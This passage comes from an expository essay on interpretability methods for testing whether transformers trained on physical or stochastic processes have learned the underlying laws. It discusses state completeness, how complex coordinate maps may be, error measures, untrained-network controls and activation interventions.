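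An investigator might use a transformer's activations as the state, since they may contain a more compact description. But *A Mechanistic Analysis of Transformers for Dynamical Systems* (2025) points out that nothing in a transformer's training directly ties its internal representation to the physical state, conserved quantities or symplectic structure. The activations at one position also needn't determine those at the next. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds a training objective to encourage this, in which a second network predicts the next activations from the present ones and the next input. For an ordinary transformer, we can fit such a predictor after training and check whether including earlier activations improves its predictions. If it does, the chosen activations aren't a complete state.

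The fourth step must limit the coordinate map's complexity, because a powerful enough map can supply the law itself, as the clock's map did for the pendulum. The strongest evidence comes from Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025). *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* studies causal abstraction, which matches a network's activations to the variables of an algorithm and checks that changing either has the same effect on the output. The paper proves that if the map can be any invertible function, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak conditions. One condition is that the activations still distinguish all the inputs, so that the map can do the rest of the computation.

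They also found such maps in practice. In one task, a language model has to choose which of two names correctly completes a sentence. With a flexible map, language models with random weights matched the proposed algorithm in 100% of the interventions, although they couldn't do the task. So the interventions in the seventh step don't make up for an unrestricted map in the fourth. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough for a perfect match, which suggests reporting how complex a map each network needs.

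A good average fit can also hide errors. He found that, without special precautions, training produced coordinate maps that hid a mismatch in regions without sample points, and the mismatch did not show up in the training loss. The test orbits should therefore include some from regions deliberately neglected in training, such as very elongated orbits that pass close to the star.

*Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees* (2025) defines two errors that we could measure for the fifth step. The forward error is the difference between the true motion, translated into the internal coordinates, and the motion there. The backward error is the difference between the internal motion, translated back, and the true motion. As with ConjTest, measuring in both directions rules out maps that send every state to a single resting point.

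*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (X, 2026) is the published work closest to the whole procedure, but it is a small study of random processes, not mechanics. Each process jumps among four hidden states and emits one of six symbols, with probabilities that depend on the state. X trained two-layer transformers to predict the symbols, sorted their activations into four clusters and matched the clusters to the hidden states. On new sequences, the jumps between clusters should then follow the true probabilities. The table gives the mismatch between the clusters' jump probabilities and the true ones, where 0 is a perfect match, for processes whose symbols reveal the hidden state to different degrees.

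| Symbols reveal the state | Trained network | Untrained network | Shuffled clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| clearly | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 |
| moderately | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 |
| hardly at all | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 |

In the first row, the trained network easily beats the shuffled clusters but is hardly better than the untrained network. Without the untrained control, we would attribute to training a structure that was mostly there before it. The same could happen with orbits, because the activations of an untrained transformer may well preserve the last two positions in its input, and a simple map can recover position and velocity from those. Such a network would fail only when it had to run on its own predictions.

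When the symbols clearly reveal the state, X also replaced activations with the centre of a chosen cluster. This reduced the mismatch between the output and the chosen state's symbol probabilities from 0.785 to 0.323, while using the centre of a wrong cluster raised it to 0.938.

Similar interventions have been made on networks trained on physical scenes, but they don't test whether a network has learned a whole law. *RigidBench* (2026) removed the directions that encode an object's position from a video model's activations, which raised the model's error far more than control removals did. The model therefore uses position, although velocity was much harder to read from it. *Physics Steering* (2025) adds vectors representing physical concepts to the activations of Walrus, a transformer trained on simulations of many physical systems, and examines how the simulated output changes. In a conjugacy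 test, the change in output would have to match a prediction in size and timing as well as in kind. For example, after a change to the activations that corresponds to the 10% push, the planet should return to its starting point after 8.95 units of time.

This is difficult in a transformer with a long context. If we alter only the activations at the latest position, the next prediction changes, but later predictions still draw on positions from the old orbit, so the effect may fade even if the network follows the right law. To avoid this, we would have to alter everything that later steps use, or treat the context as the state and replace every position in it with one from the new orbit.
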